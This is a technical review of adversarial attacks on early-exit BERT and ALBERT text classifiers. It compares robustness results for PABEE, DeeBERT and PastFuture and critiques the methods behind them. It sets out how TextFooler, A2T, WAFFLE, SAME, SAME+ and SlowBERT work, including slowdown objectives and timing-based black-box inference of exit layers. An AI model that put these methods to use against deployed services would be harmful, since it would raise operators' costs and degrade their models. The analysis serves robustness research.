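The main evidence that early exit protects text classifiers comes from a TextFooler experiment in the PABEE paper. The early-exit models kept more of their accuracy than an ordinary ALBERT, and the patience rule did better than a confidence-based one. Three years later, Coalson and colleagues ran the same attack on more tasks, and the model with the patience rule lost far more accuracy than the one with DeeBERT's entropy rule. Neither team tested the same trained weights both with and without early exit.

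### TextFooler on ALBERT with and without exits

Zhou and colleagues attacked three versions of ALBERT-base. One was an ordinary fine-tuned model that ran all twelve layers. The other two had an internal classifier at every layer, and one stopped by the Shallow-Deep rule and the other by the patience rule. They tested the models on MNLI, a similar inference dataset called SNLI, and Yelp reviews, which the models classified as positive or negative. MNLI has a "matched" test set, with the same kinds of text as the training data, and a "mismatched" one, with other kinds.

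| Measure | Dataset | Full-depth ALBERT | Shallow-Deep | PABEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | SNLI | 89.6% | 89.4% | 89.9% |
| | MNLI matched | 84.1% | 82.2% | 85.0% |
| | MNLI mismatched | 83.2% | 80.5% | 84.8% |
| | Yelp | 97.2% | 97.2% | 97.4% |
| After-attack accuracy | SNLI | 5.5% | 9.2% | 19.3% |
| | MNLI matched | 9.8% | 15.4% | 30.2% |
| | MNLI mismatched | 7.9% | 13.8% | 25.6% |
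| | Yelp | 7.3% | 11.4% | 18.1% |
| Average queries | SNLI | 58 | 64 | 75 |
| | MNLI matched | 80 | 82 | 88 |
| | MNLI mismatched | 86 | 86 | 93 |
| | Yelp | 841 | 870 | 897 |

PABEE's after-attack accuracy was more than three times that of full-depth ALBERT on SNLI and MNLI, and about two and a half times as high on Yelp. PABEE was still fragile, as TextFooler fooled it on 64% of the matched MNLI examples it had classified correctly before the attack, compared with 81% for Shallow-Deep and 88% for full-depth ALBERT.

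Zhou and colleagues also cite the higher query counts as a sign of protection and call the increase large. It was 29% on SNLI, but only 10% on matched MNLI and 7% on Yelp. An increase from 80 to 88 queries per text would probably not stop an attacker.

The Shallow-Deep version relies on a single classifier to decide when to stop, yet it did better than full-depth ALBERT on every dataset, by about four to six points. It should have done worse if one overconfident early classifier were an easy target. Stopping early may have helped even without any agreement between classifiers. Alternatively, training the exits may have made the network harder to attack, which would have helped both early-exit versions.

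The comparison between Shallow-Deep and PABEE is better controlled than the one with full-depth ALBERT. In their main experiments, Zhou and colleagues used the same internal classifiers with each exit rule. If they also did so in the attack experiments, differences in training don't explain why PABEE did better.

Part of PABEE's 15-point lead over Shallow-Deep after the attack could come from running more layers. Zhou and colleagues don't state the patience, the Shallow-Deep threshold or the speed-up for the attack test. They give a patience of 6 only for their main GLUE comparison, where PABEE ran at 1.57x and Shallow-Deep at 1.95x, which means Shallow-Deep stopped about a layer and a half earlier on average. In the attack test, Shallow-Deep's accuracy on matched MNLI before the attack was 2.8 points below PABEE's, which suggests that it was again stopping earlier.

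Zhou and colleagues also didn't test for gradient masking. They didn't recalibrate the probabilities that TextFooler used or check whether texts that fooled one version also fooled the others. They report medians of five runs for their GLUE results but don't say how many runs or texts the attack results cover.

### Models that are always shallow

Experiments on compressed models count against the idea that PABEE's advantage comes simply from using fewer layers. In *Beyond Preserved Accuracy*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), a team that overlaps with PABEE's, ran TextFooler on MNLI against BERT-base and several smaller or faster versions of it. None of these models had early exits, so each ran a fixed number of layers on every input.

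| Model | Layers | Original accuracy (matched) | After-attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12 | 84.5% | 8.1% |
| First six layers of BERT, fine-tuned | 6 | 81.1% | 4.4% |
| DistilBERT | 6 | 82.4% | 5.9% |
| BERT with 45% of attention heads removed | 12 | 80.9% | 9.1% |
| BERT with weights rounded to 8 bits | 12 | 80.7% | 40.2% |
| The rounded model, fine-tuned again | 12 | 82.9% | 7.1% |

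The six-layer BERT runs twice as fast as the full model, about the speed of a fairly aggressive early-exit model, but it was less robust than the full model. If the same holds for ALBERT, PABEE's gain in robustness must have come from the training, from choosing a different depth for each text, or from the way the exits affect the attack, rather than simply from using fewer layers.

*Compressed models are NOT miniature versions of large models* (2024) reports a similar pattern on film reviews with another standard attack, BERT-Attack, which finds the most influential words and uses a BERT model to suggest replacements that fit the context. BERT-large's performance fell by 40%. The compressed models' performance fell further, and TinyBERT, the smallest, lost the most. The models differ in width and pretraining as well as depth, so these results are weaker evidence about depth than those for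 the six-layer BERT.

Xu and colleagues also tested quantisation, which rounds the trained weights to 8-bit numbers and leaves the model's depth unchanged. It raised after-attack accuracy by 32 points, compared with PABEE's 20 points on the same task. Fine-tuning the rounded model again removed the whole gain and left the model slightly less robust than the original BERT. They also combined quantisation with other methods. A six-layer model that they quantised as the last step ran at 3.6x speed and kept 36.5% accuracy under attack.

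Xu and colleagues suggest that rounding acts as regularisation, which stops the model from fitting its training data too closely. *The Impact of Quantization on the Robustness of Transformer-based Text Classifiers* (2024) also found that quantisation helped BERT and DistilBERT against TextFooler and two other word-substitution attacks, PWWS and PSO. Its explanation is that less precise weights make a model less sensitive to small changes in the input. Alternatively, rounding may distort the small differences in probability that TextFooler uses to choose words. That would be masking, because texts that fool the model would still exist.

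TextFooler's success rate can change by tens of percentage points even when the number of layers and classifiers stays the same, so PABEE's gain isn't enough to show that agreement between its classifiers protected it.

### Three early-exit methods under TextFooler and A2T

Coalson and colleagues tested three early-exit methods on seven GLUE tasks. They built DeeBERT on BERT-base, and PABEE and PastFuture on ALBERT-base. They set DeeBERT's entropy threshold for a 1.5x speed-up, PABEE's patience to 6, and PastFuture's threshold for a 2x speed-up.

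Three of the tasks are new here. In QNLI, the model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question; in QQP, whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing; and in CoLA, whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. Each cell below gives the accuracy in per cent before any attack, after TextFooler and after A2T, in that order. A dash means Coalson and colleagues give no result.

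| Task | DeeBERT (BERT) | PABEE (ALBERT) | PastFuture (ALBERT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 63 → 48 / 52 | 79 → 34 / 57 | 74 → 41 / 58 |
| MRPC | 82 → 75 / 75 | 87 → 37 / 63 | 88 → 36 / 58 |
| QNLI | 88 → 78 / 81 | 91 → 33 / 71 | 92 → 52 / 74 |
| QQP | 92 → 67 / 74 | 92 → 31 / 61 | 92 → 50 / 64 |
| MNLI | – | 83 → 25 / 52 | 86 → 42 / 59 |
| SST-2 | – | 93 → 22 / 76 | – |
| CoLA | 79 → 57 / 66 | 82 → 5 / 38 | – |

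On the four tasks with results for all three methods, TextFooler lowered accuracy by an average of 14 points for DeeBERT, 42 for PastFuture and 54 for PABEE. A2T did less damage, as expected from its stricter limits on replacements, with average losses of 11 points for DeeBERT, 23 for PastFuture and 24 for PABEE.

These results are consistent with the PABEE figures. Coalson and colleagues measured 25% accuracy for PABEE on MNLI after a TextFooler attack, close to the 30.2% and 25.6% that Zhou and colleagues found on the two MNLI test sets. Full-depth ALBERT had fallen below 10% on both sets, so PABEE may still be more robust than an ordinary ALBERT.

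The results call into question whether patience is a more robust exit rule than confidence. DeeBERT uses a confidence-based rule and lost far less accuracy than PABEE on every task they share. PastFuture also exits when entropy is low, and it runs on ALBERT like PABEE. It kept more accuracy than PABEE on four of their five shared tasks under each attack, despite exiting earlier on average. PastFuture isn't a clean test of the confidence rule, though, because each of its predictions combines the states of all the layers run so far, which may give it some of the benefit of an ensemble without a patience counter.

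### Does the backbone explain the difference?

DeeBERT and PABEE may differ in robustness because they use different backbones, the pretrained models underneath the exits. DeeBERT ran on BERT and PABEE on ALBERT, and BERT might be the more robust of the two.

The full-depth results give little support to this idea. In tests by Xu and colleagues, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on MNLI to 8.1%. In the PABEE paper, it reduced ALBERT's to 9.8% and 7.9% on the two MNLI test sets. On Yelp, Jin and colleagues reduced BERT to 6.6%, compared with 7.3% for ALBERT. These numbers come from separate experiments, but the differences between BERT and ALBERT are all far smaller than the 45-point gap between DeeBERT and PABEE on QNLI.

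Coalson and colleagues also compared the BERT and ALBERT backbones more directly, though with a different attack. They ran PABEE on both against WAFFLE, a slowdown attack they adapted from TextFooler. After the attack, accuracy on MNLI was 30% with either backbone. On SST-2 it was 55% with BERT and 56% with ALBERT, and on QQP it was 69% and 71%. Changing the backbone therefore made almost no difference to post-attack accuracy on these tasks.

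They also ran all three exit methods on BERT. On QQP, WAFFLE reduced DeeBERT's accuracy from 91% to 76%, PastFuture's to 72% and PABEE's to 69%. PABEE again did worst, but by only 7 points relative to DeeBERT, compared with 36 points under TextFooler on different backbones.

*Dynamic Transformers Provide a False Sense of Efficiency* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) likewise found no clear winner on BERT with its slowdown attack, SAME. The word-level version reduced both DeeBERT and PABEE from about 90% to about 64% on SST-2. On mismatched MNLI, DeeBERT fell from 85% to 53% and PABEE from 82% to 58%.

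These attacks push most texts towards the last layer, so final accuracy depends heavily on the last classifier and only partly on the exit rule. The results are therefore much better evidence about the backbone than about which exit rule resists an ordinary attack.

### Did TextFooler work properly on DeeBERT?

DeeBERT's 78% accuracy on QNLI under TextFooler is hard to reconcile with the attack's effect on an ordinary BERT. Either early exit greatly protected DeeBERT, or TextFooler's search missed word substitutions that would have worked.

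WAFFLE's results are evidence that TextFooler searches poorly for texts that fool DeeBERT. WAFFLE tries only to delay the exit, yet it lowered DeeBERT's accuracy to 62% on QNLI and 61% on MRPC. TextFooler, which aims for a wrong label, lowered it to 78% and 75%. Both attacks draw replacements from the same kind of synonym list and apply the same kind of similarity check. WAFFLE probably changes more words, because it continues until the model is slow enough or the words run out, while TextFooler stops at the first wrong label. But TextFooler could have continued on the texts it failed to flip, so it probably missed fooling texts within its reach. On RTE, QQP and CoLA, TextFooler lowered DeeBERT's accuracy more than WAFFLE did, so the problem doesn't affect every task equally.

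Chen and colleagues give another reason to doubt DeeBERT's apparent strength. When they modified SAME to cause wrong predictions as well, DeeBERT's accuracy on mismatched MNLI fell to 7.6%. However, their attack has more freedom than TextFooler because it doesn't restrict replacements to synonyms.

The attack could search poorly because of how it uses the model's output. TextFooler depends on the probability of the true class, and a 12-layer early-exit model could supply any of twelve such probabilities.

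If TextFooler uses scores from the classifier where the model exits, DeeBERT's entropy threshold limits the range of scores available to the attack, which can hide useful word replacements. PABEE has no such threshold, so its scores may guide the attack better, even though they can change abruptly between layers.

If TextFooler uses the last classifier's outputs while the experimenter measures accuracy with early exit switched on, the attack would target the full-depth model, and the reported accuracy would show how often the same texts also fool the exits. DeeBERT trains its internal classifiers on a frozen network, so they may share fewer errors with the last layer than PABEE's jointly trained ones do. If so, DeeBERT would look much more robust than PABEE, but an attacker could remove that advantage by using the exits' outputs directly.

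Coalson and colleagues don't say in the paper which output the two standard attacks read. In their code repository's instructions, they say only that they adapted TextAttack, an open-source attack framework, to models with several exits. The answer should be in the attack code.

It is also unclear how Coalson and colleagues trained DeeBERT. They write that all three methods fine-tune the entire model after attaching the exits, but DeeBERT's second stage freezes everything except the internal classifiers. They used the original source code, so this may be loose wording. If they did train DeeBERT jointly, the explanation based on frozen layers wouldn't apply.

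For these reasons, the 78% isn't good evidence that DeeBERT is robust, and the gap between 78% and 33% isn't good evidence that patience is a weak rule. The PABEE paper's ranking is also in doubt because the speeds weren't matched. The two studies therefore don't settle which rule better resists a standard attack.

### Altered texts that no longer deserve their label

After-attack accuracy counts a changed prediction as an error, which assumes that the altered text should keep its original label. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) examined four word-substitution attacks on BERT in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They asked people to judge individual replacements and used a probabilistic analysis to extend those judgements to whole texts. They concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed didn't preserve the meaning. Training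 BERT on similarly altered texts and adding a processing step reduced the success rates of leading attacks to below 5%.

Hauser and colleagues' figure suggests that very low after-attack accuracies exaggerate how easily a careful attacker could fool these models. It isn't the share of wrong labels, though, because a text can lose some of its meaning and still deserve the same label. A garbled film review, for example, may still be clearly negative.

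The problem is worst for CoLA, where PABEE fell from 82% to 5%. Replacing a word can easily make a grammatical sentence ungrammatical, and a model that then changes its answer is right. For example, Coalson and colleagues used WAFFLE to change the CoLA sentence "I'll work on it if I can" to "I'll task on it if me can". They found that TextFooler and A2T produce similar grammatical mismatches. The CoLA results are therefore better left out of any ranking of the exit rules.

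Bad replacements may also distort comparisons on other tasks. If a replacement doesn't fool the model, the attack replaces more words, so the texts that fool a more robust model are likely to be more damaged than those that fool a weak one. A comparison would be fairer if people checked a sample of the texts that fooled each model and the experimenters counted only those that kept their original label.

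### Later tests

Other researchers have since repeated the claim that early exit improves robustness. *A Survey of Early Exit Deep Neural Networks in NLP* lists improved robustness among the benefits of early exit, and Chen and colleagues mention the claim as background, citing the PABEE paper and a study of image classifiers.

Chen and colleagues ran TextFooler, PWWS, A2T and two other standard attacks on DeeBERT and PABEE, both with BERT as the backbone. They tested each model at two exit settings, one that reduced performance by less than 2% of the original and one that reduced it by less than 4%. This design could have provided an independent test of whether a looser exit rule makes a model easier to fool. But they were studying speed, and for the standard attacks they published only the number of layers the models ran, which barely increased, and not how often the models were wrong.

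In the SlowBERT paper, Zhang and colleagues reported accuracy under several exit rules, but for their own slowdown attack rather than a standard attack. They trained an ALBERT with exits and tried three confidence thresholds, from 0.85 to 0.95, and patience counts of 3, 5 and 7. When the attack had full access to the model, accuracy on SST-2 was between 63.5% and 65.0% at all six settings. On MRPC, the confidence threshold made little difference, but accuracy rose from 66% at the lowest patience count to 78% at the highest. The results table gives no accuracy for the full-depth model under attack. A slowdown attack cannot slow that model down, but the model could still have been tested on the altered texts.

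No published study appears to compare the accuracy of DeeBERT and full-depth BERT under TextFooler, PWWS or BERT-Attack. Nor does any study appear to have measured how changing the exit threshold affects accuracy under a standard attack.

### What the comparisons leave uncontrolled

The table lists what the two main studies held fixed.

| Factor | Zhou and colleagues | Coalson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
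| Backbone | ALBERT for every model | BERT for DeeBERT, ALBERT for PABEE and PastFuture |
| Training of the exits | Joint training for the early-exit models, none for the full-depth model | A different method for each model |
| Exit setting | Not stated | 1.5x for DeeBERT, patience 6 for PABEE, 2x for PastFuture |
| Query budget | Average counts but no stated limit | No counts alongside the accuracies |
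| Same weights at full depth | Not tested | Not tested |

The last row is the most relevant to whether stopping early changes robustness. On matched MNLI, Zhou and colleagues measured an accuracy of 9.8% for an ordinary ALBERT and 30.2% for a jointly trained ALBERT that stopped early. The accuracy of the jointly trained ALBERT when it runs all twelve layers is missing. If it were 28%, training would account for nearly all of the gain and early exit for about 2 points. If it were 10%, the exit rule would account for nearly all of the gain. If it were above 30.2%, stopping early would reduce robustness, and the larger gain from joint training would hide the loss.

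The closest published figures come from a defence experiment by Coalson and colleagues. They trained PABEE on texts altered by A2T, after which it practically never exited early at a patience of 6 and was effectively a full-depth model. TextFooler reduced this model's accuracy to 5% on SST-2 and 8% on RTE, compared with 22% and 34% for the ordinary PABEE model, which did exit early. This may mean that joint training alone gives little protection and that the exit rule matters. But training on altered texts also changed the weights, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the exit rule.

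A proper test would run TextFooler separately on the same model with early exit on and off, give both attacks the same query limit, and repeat the comparison at several speeds. On a 12-layer model, setting PABEE's patience to 12 turns early exit off because the counter can never get that high. For DeeBERT, an entropy threshold of zero does the same. Adding a conventionally fine-tuned model would show how much of the difference comes from training. This is unnecessary for DeeBERT with its original two-stage training, since the model is already an ordinary BERT when its exits are off.

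Coalson and colleagues have published their fine-tuned models and attack scripts, so other researchers could run the full-depth comparison without training new models.

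## Attacks that take the exit rule into account

TextFooler and A2T search for texts that the model mislabels, regardless of when it stops. Three attacks published in 2023 instead search for texts on which the exit rule never triggers: WAFFLE (Coalson and colleagues), SAME (Chen and colleagues), and SlowBERT (Zhang and colleagues). These slowdown attacks follow DeepSloth, an earlier attack on image classifiers by Hong and colleagues.

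An attacker might want to raise an operator's costs, delay a service's answers or drain a phone's battery. The damage is limited because no text can make a 12-layer model run more than 12 layers. If the model normally runs at a 1.5x speedup, an attack can increase its computation by a factor of 1.5 at most. But an operator who has relied on the speedup may still run short of capacity. A server that handles 100 texts a second at a 2x speedup can handle only about 50 if every text goes to the last layer.

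If early exit protects a classifier against attacks that cause wrong labels, slowdown attacks should remove that protection by preventing early exits. An attacker can also search for texts that the classifier both processes slowly and mislabels, as Chen and colleagues did with a variant called SAME+. SAME+ is the hardest test so far of the claim that patience makes a classifier robust.

### How standard attacks affect speed

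Chen and colleagues tested five standard attacks and concluded that they do little harm to a model's speed. On SST-2, DeeBERT ran at 2.40x without an attack, using 5.0 layers per text. TextFooler slowed it to 1.83x, or 6.6 layers, and A2T only to 2.35x. On QQP, PWWS made DeeBERT slightly faster. HotFlip, a white-box attack, raised the speed of a DeeBERT built on RoBERTa (a relative of BERT with longer pretraining) from 2.09x to 6.48x.

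The side effects can be large, though. TextFooler cut DeeBERT's speedup on MNLI from 1.40x to 1.20x, which halved the gain. In Coalson and colleagues' experiments, it lowered PastFuture's efficacy on MNLI from 0.50 to 0.24 but raised DeeBERT's efficacy on QQP from 0.36 to 0.40.

Coalson and colleagues suggest that standard attacks often make the internal classifiers confident in a wrong label, so the model exits early with that answer. That would explain why DeeBERT's accuracy on QQP fell sharply while texts exited slightly sooner. The slowdowns may come from texts on which the classifiers' confidence fluctuates. *Understanding, Uncovering, and Mitigating the Causes of Inference Slowdown for Language Models* (Varma, Numanoglu and colleagues, 2024) traced the slowdown of BERT with early exits to confidence that rises and falls between layers, according to a survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues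 (2026), *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*.

### Two ways to prevent an early exit

A confidence-based rule and a patience rule fail under different conditions. Suppose a six-layer model classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The confidence-based rule stops when the top probability exceeds 0.9. The patience rule, with a patience of 3, stops after four matching labels in a row. If a rule's condition is never met, the model returns the last classifier's prediction. The table gives hypothetical probabilities of "positive" at each layer for a positive review and three altered versions of it.

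| Text | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Confidence-based rule | Patience rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | layer 3, positive | layer 4, positive |
| Version A | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.56 | layer 6, positive | layer 4, positive |
| Version B | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.10 | layer 1, positive | layer 6, negative |
| Version C | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.45 | layer 6, negative | layer 6, negative |

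In version A, every classifier assigns nearly equal probabilities to all categories. None of these probabilities passes 0.9, so the confidence-based rule never triggers. But all six classifiers give "positive" a slightly higher probability, and the patience counter ignores the size of the probabilities, so the patience rule still stops at layer 4.

In version B, each classifier disagrees with the one before it, so the patience counter stays at zero and the patience rule runs through every layer. The confidence-based rule stops at layer 1. Version C combines near-uniform predictions with disagreement, so neither rule exits early. Both rules also return the wrong label, because the last classifier now gives the correct label a probability just below 50%.

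### What each attack tries to maximise

WAFFLE pushes every internal classifier towards a uniform prediction. Coalson and colleagues score each classifier by summing the absolute differences between its probabilities and the uniform distribution, dividing by the number of categories minus one, and subtracting the result from 1. With two categories, the score is 1 − |2p − 1|, where p is the probability of "positive", so a classifier at 0.50 scores 1 and one at 0.95 scores 0.1. The published formula adds up the scores of all the exits, but they describe the total as lying between 0 and 1, so they presumably take an average.

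WAFFLE otherwise follows TextFooler's procedure, using this score in place of the probability of the correct label. It stops when the score reaches a preset level, and returns the altered text even if it runs out of words to replace first. Coalson and colleagues also built a version based on A2T. Both versions need the output of every internal classifier, which would not be available from a service that returns only a final prediction.

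In the example above, the first five classifiers give an average score of 0.93 for version A and 0.94 for version C. WAFFLE's objective therefore rates them almost equally, although of the two only version C defeats the patience rule. Version B also defeats it but scores 0.13, lower than the original review's 0.24.

SAME has a separate loss for each kind of exit rule. The first is the cross-entropy between each classifier's prediction and the uniform distribution, which is similar in purpose to WAFFLE's score. The second promotes disagreement between classifiers by giving each one a target label and lowering the cross-entropy between its prediction and that target. The target is the classifier's current top label if this differs from the previous layer's target, and otherwise its second-ranked label. With two categories, the targets alternate between positive and negative. The total loss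 at each layer is a weighted mix of the two losses.

SAME also weights the layers according to where the text currently exits. Layers before the exit share a constant weight. From the exit onwards, the weight is β raised to the number of layers past the exit. If β were 2, for example, and a text exited at layer 4, layers 4, 5 and 6 would get weights of 1, 2 and 4. The reasoning is that the model already continues past the layers before the exit, so changing their outputs further gains little.

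SAME uses the gradient of this loss to rank the words, then generates 100 candidate replacements for a chosen word. It keeps the five altered texts that exit latest and continues from those, changing up to 10% of the words in total. The word-level version uses the gradient to choose replacements from the whole vocabulary. A character-level version introduces typos and look-alike characters instead.

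Chen and colleagues tested the parts of the objective separately on PABEE, using BERT. On QNLI, the disagreement loss alone cut the speedup from 1.58x to 1.11x, and the complete attack cut it to 1.10x. On SST-2, the speedup fell from 1.98x to 1.15x with the disagreement loss alone and to 1.08x with the complete attack. The disagreement loss therefore accounts for nearly all of the slowdown under a patience rule, as the example suggests.

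SlowBERT has the simplest objective, because it measures the exit layer directly:

H = 100 × (exit layer) − (cross-entropy between the exit classifier's prediction and the uniform distribution)

Because of the factor of 100, the exit layer determines almost every comparison, and the second term ranks texts that exit at the same layer. For example, a text that exits at layer 4 with a top probability of 0.95 has H = 398.5. Lowering the probability to 0.91 raises H slightly to 398.7 and brings the text closer to a threshold of 0.9. A text that exits at layer 5 has a higher H than both, 497.7, even with a probability of 0.99.

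Zhang and colleagues added the second term to break ties between replacements, which would otherwise be common because the exit layer is a whole number. Like TextFooler, SlowBERT ranks words by deleting them one at a time. It then tries small spelling changes and the nearest neighbour in a set of word vectors, and keeps a change only if it raises H above the best value so far. It stops when the text reaches the last layer.

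### How much the models slowed down

Coalson and colleagues report efficacy and Chen and colleagues report speed-up, so the table converts both to an approximate average number of layers used out of twelve. The SAME results are for the word-level version and the stricter of its two exit settings, which limited the loss in clean performance from early exit to less than 2%.

| Attack and task | Model | Layers before | Layers after |
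|---|---|---|---|
| WAFFLE, QNLI | DeeBERT (BERT) | 8.3 | 11.3 |
| | PABEE (ALBERT) | 8.8 | 11.8 |
| | PastFuture (ALBERT) | 6.5 | 11.7 |
| SAME, QNLI | DeeBERT (BERT) | 7.2 | 10.7 |
| | PABEE (ALBERT) | 6.1 | 9.4 |
| SAME, SST-2 | DeeBERT (BERT) | 5.0 | 10.9 |
| | PABEE (BERT) | 7.2 | 11.4 |

On QNLI, WAFFLE cut PABEE's efficacy from 0.31 to 0.06, close to the 0.04 of a model that never exits early. TextFooler cut it to 0.18, and the A2T version of WAFFLE cut it only to 0.23. Each comparison uses the same trained model before and after an attack, so differences in training can't explain the slowdowns.

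SAME removed about 80% of the efficiency gain on average, where the gain is the speed-up beyond 1x. For example, DeeBERT's speed-up on SST-2 fell from 2.40x to 1.10x, which is a loss of 93% of the gain. The share of reviews that needed at least eleven layers rose from 3% to 77%. The attack was about as effective on the 24-layer BERT-large, where it removed 89% of the gain.

The backbone had a large effect. On SST-2, DeeBERT lost only about half of its speed gain when Chen and colleagues built it on RoBERTa, and they suggest that RoBERTa's longer pretraining on more text made it steadier. Lowering the limit on changed words from 10% to 3% helped less, and SAME still removed about 70% of the gain on average from both DeeBERT and PABEE on BERT. Since 3% of a 20-word review is less than one word, the limit presumably rounds up, and changing one well-chosen word was often enough to slow the model.

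WAFFLE increased running time as well as the layer count. On one GPU, it increased DeeBERT's total time by 21% on QQP and 38% on MRPC, with increases between those figures on three other tasks.

Coalson and colleagues conclude that more complex exit mechanisms are more vulnerable, because PastFuture lost the most efficacy, followed by PABEE and then DeeBERT. But PastFuture also had the highest efficacy before the attack. On QNLI, the efficacies after WAFFLE were 0.10 for DeeBERT, 0.06 for PABEE and 0.07 for PastFuture, and on RTE PastFuture kept the most efficacy of the three. The evidence that all three mechanisms fail under attack is therefore stronger than the evidence that the more complex ones are more vulnerable.

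### SlowBERT's 4.57-fold increase

Zhang and colleagues report that SlowBERT increased the computation needed for inference by a factor of 4.57 in the worst case. Readers can check this figure against the paper's full results for ALBERT on SST-2. Zhang and colleagues also ran their search with DeepSloth's objective, which, like WAFFLE's, pushes every prediction towards a uniform distribution over the classes. The table gives average exit layers for attacks with full access to the model.

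| Exit rule | No attack | Uniform objective | SlowBERT | SlowBERT / no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence 0.85 | 1.49 | 4.11 | 6.21 | 4.17 |
| Confidence 0.90 | 1.89 | 6.85 | 8.97 | 4.74 |
| Confidence 0.95 | 2.32 | 8.91 | 10.21 | 4.40 |
| Patience 3 | 4.32 | 5.45 | 9.21 | 2.13 |
| Patience 5 | 6.35 | 8.16 | 10.91 | 1.72 |
| Patience 7 | 8.26 | 10.34 | 11.54 | 1.40 |

The largest ratio is 4.74, and none of the ratios equals the headline figure of 4.57, including those for BERT, for MRPC and for the version of the attack with limited access. A fixed overhead per text equal to about a tenth of a layer would explain the small discrepancy by lowering 4.74 to 4.57, but Zhang and colleagues don't say how they calculated the headline figure.

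A more important limitation is that the figure may not apply to other models, because it depends on a model that exits before layer 2 on average, a speed-up of 6.3x. DeeBERT ran at 2.40x on the same task in Chen and colleagues' tests, so no attack could have multiplied its computation by more than 2.40. For patience rules, SlowBERT's largest increase in computation on ALBERT and SST-2 was 2.13x. A cautious exit rule sends more attacked texts through every layer, but an attack can slow the model less because early exits were saving less computation.

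The table also supports the example with versions A, B and C. At a patience of 3, the uniform objective delayed the exit by about one layer, while SlowBERT delayed it by nearly five. On MRPC with BERT and a patience of 5, the uniform objective made exits slightly earlier.

WAFFLE nevertheless removed almost all of PABEE's speedup with a uniform objective. One likely reason is that Coalson and colleagues used a patience of 6. When every classifier's output is near 50%, small fluctuations occasionally flip a label, which makes a run of seven matching labels unlikely. The results for the uniform objective at a patience of 7 fit this explanation. WAFFLE also has no fixed limit on how many words it changes.

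### SAME+ and the protection from patience

Zhou and colleagues attributed PABEE's advantage under TextFooler to the need to fool several classifiers in a row. SAME+ tests this explanation by rewarding wrong answers as well as late exits. It maximizes a score equal to the exit layer, plus 0.5 if the predicted label is wrong. An extra layer adds more to this score than a wrong label does, so the label mainly breaks ties between texts that exit at the same layer. SAME+ should therefore slow the model about as much as SAME does, and in the experiments it did.

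Chen and colleagues ran both attacks on DeeBERT and PABEE, using BERT for each. The table shows accuracy, with the speed-up in brackets.

| Task | Attack | DeeBERT | PABEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | None | 89.9% (2.40x) | 90.8% (1.66x) |
| | SAME, words | 63.5% (1.10x) | 64.2% (1.05x) |
| | SAME+, words | 24.1% (1.10x) | 20.1% (1.05x) |
| | SAME+, characters | 40.4% (1.14x) | 45.4% (1.14x) |
| MNLI mismatched | None | 85.4% (1.42x) | 82.4% (1.35x) |
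| | SAME, words | 53.0% (1.01x) | 58.4% (1.01x) |
| | SAME+, words | 7.6% (1.01x) | 4.6% (1.00x) |
| | SAME+, characters | 13.9% (1.02x) | 16.2% (1.02x) |

PABEE did slightly worse than DeeBERT under the word-level attack and slightly better under the character-level attack. But in Zhou and colleagues' earlier TextFooler test, PABEE's accuracy on MNLI was nearly twice that of the Shallow-Deep rule.

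Chen and colleagues attribute the change to disagreement between neighbouring classifiers. The patience counter stays low, so the model takes its answer from the last classifier alone and loses the ensemble effect. Slowing the model also helps cause errors, and vice versa, because SAME's loss includes the last classifier and a prediction close to 50% needs only a small further change to flip.

This is good evidence that a patience rule does not stop an attacker who takes it into account, but not that early exit makes a model easier to fool than full depth. Chen and colleagues didn't run SAME+ against a full-depth BERT, and the TextFooler test is only loosely comparable because SAME+ uses gradients and isn't limited to synonyms.

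The MNLI result allows a rough comparison of PABEE with and without early exit on identical weights. PABEE's speed-up under SAME+ was 1.00x after rounding, so at most about 6% of the texts can have exited before layer 12. The rest got the same answer they would have got with early exit switched off. Full-depth PABEE could therefore have been right on at most about 11% of all the attacked texts, so turning off early exit would not have restored its accuracy.

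A separate attack on the full-depth version might find more or fewer successful adversarial texts. But SAME+ suggests a limit on how robust a patience rule can be. If an attacker can always force the last classifier to make the decision, patience can add protection only against attackers who don't try to do this.

### Attackers with limited access

SAME needs the model's parameters and gradients, which the operator of a public service would normally keep private. Zhang and colleagues therefore designed a second version of SlowBERT that infers the exit layer from the response time. Each extra layer adds roughly the same delay, so response times cluster by exit layer. The attacker sends the service many ordinary texts, clusters the response times, and uses the best-fitting number of clusters to estimate the number of exits. The method correctly found twelve exits, and it identified early exit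 layers almost perfectly and later ones more than 85% of the time.

With these estimates, SlowBERT was almost as effective as the version with full access. For ALBERT on SST-2 with a confidence threshold of 0.90, it delayed the average exit to layer 8.76, compared with 8.97 with full access. It averaged between 54 and 89 queries per review. The attacker still received the probabilities from the exit classifier, and Zhang and colleagues ran all the experiments on one server. Network delays, batching and other users' requests would make the response times of a public service much harder to interpret.

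An attacker can also craft texts using their own model and send them to the victim. Coalson and colleagues tested three versions of this attack with WAFFLE, and the table shows the victim's efficacy before and after each one.

| What differs between the two models | RTE | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed only (PastFuture on BERT) | 0.50 → 0.25 | 0.51 → 0.33 |
| Exit method (PABEE to PastFuture, both on BERT) | 0.50 → 0.29 | 0.51 → 0.38 |
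| Backbone (PABEE on BERT to PABEE on ALBERT) | 0.22 → 0.21 | 0.36 → 0.34 |

Knowing the backbone mattered more than knowing the exit rule. The results Chen and colleagues report fit Coalson and colleagues' finding better than they fit Chen and colleagues' own claim that the exit rule is the first factor in whether SAME's texts transfer. Chen and colleagues measured transfer on two tasks, with two versions of SAME and two target models, for a total of eight comparisons. In seven of them, texts made on a model with the target's backbone but a different exit rule removed more of the target's gain than texts made on a model with the target's exit rule but a different backbone. Across all source models, transferred texts removed 10% to 55% of DeeBERT's gain and 12% to 39% of PABEE's.

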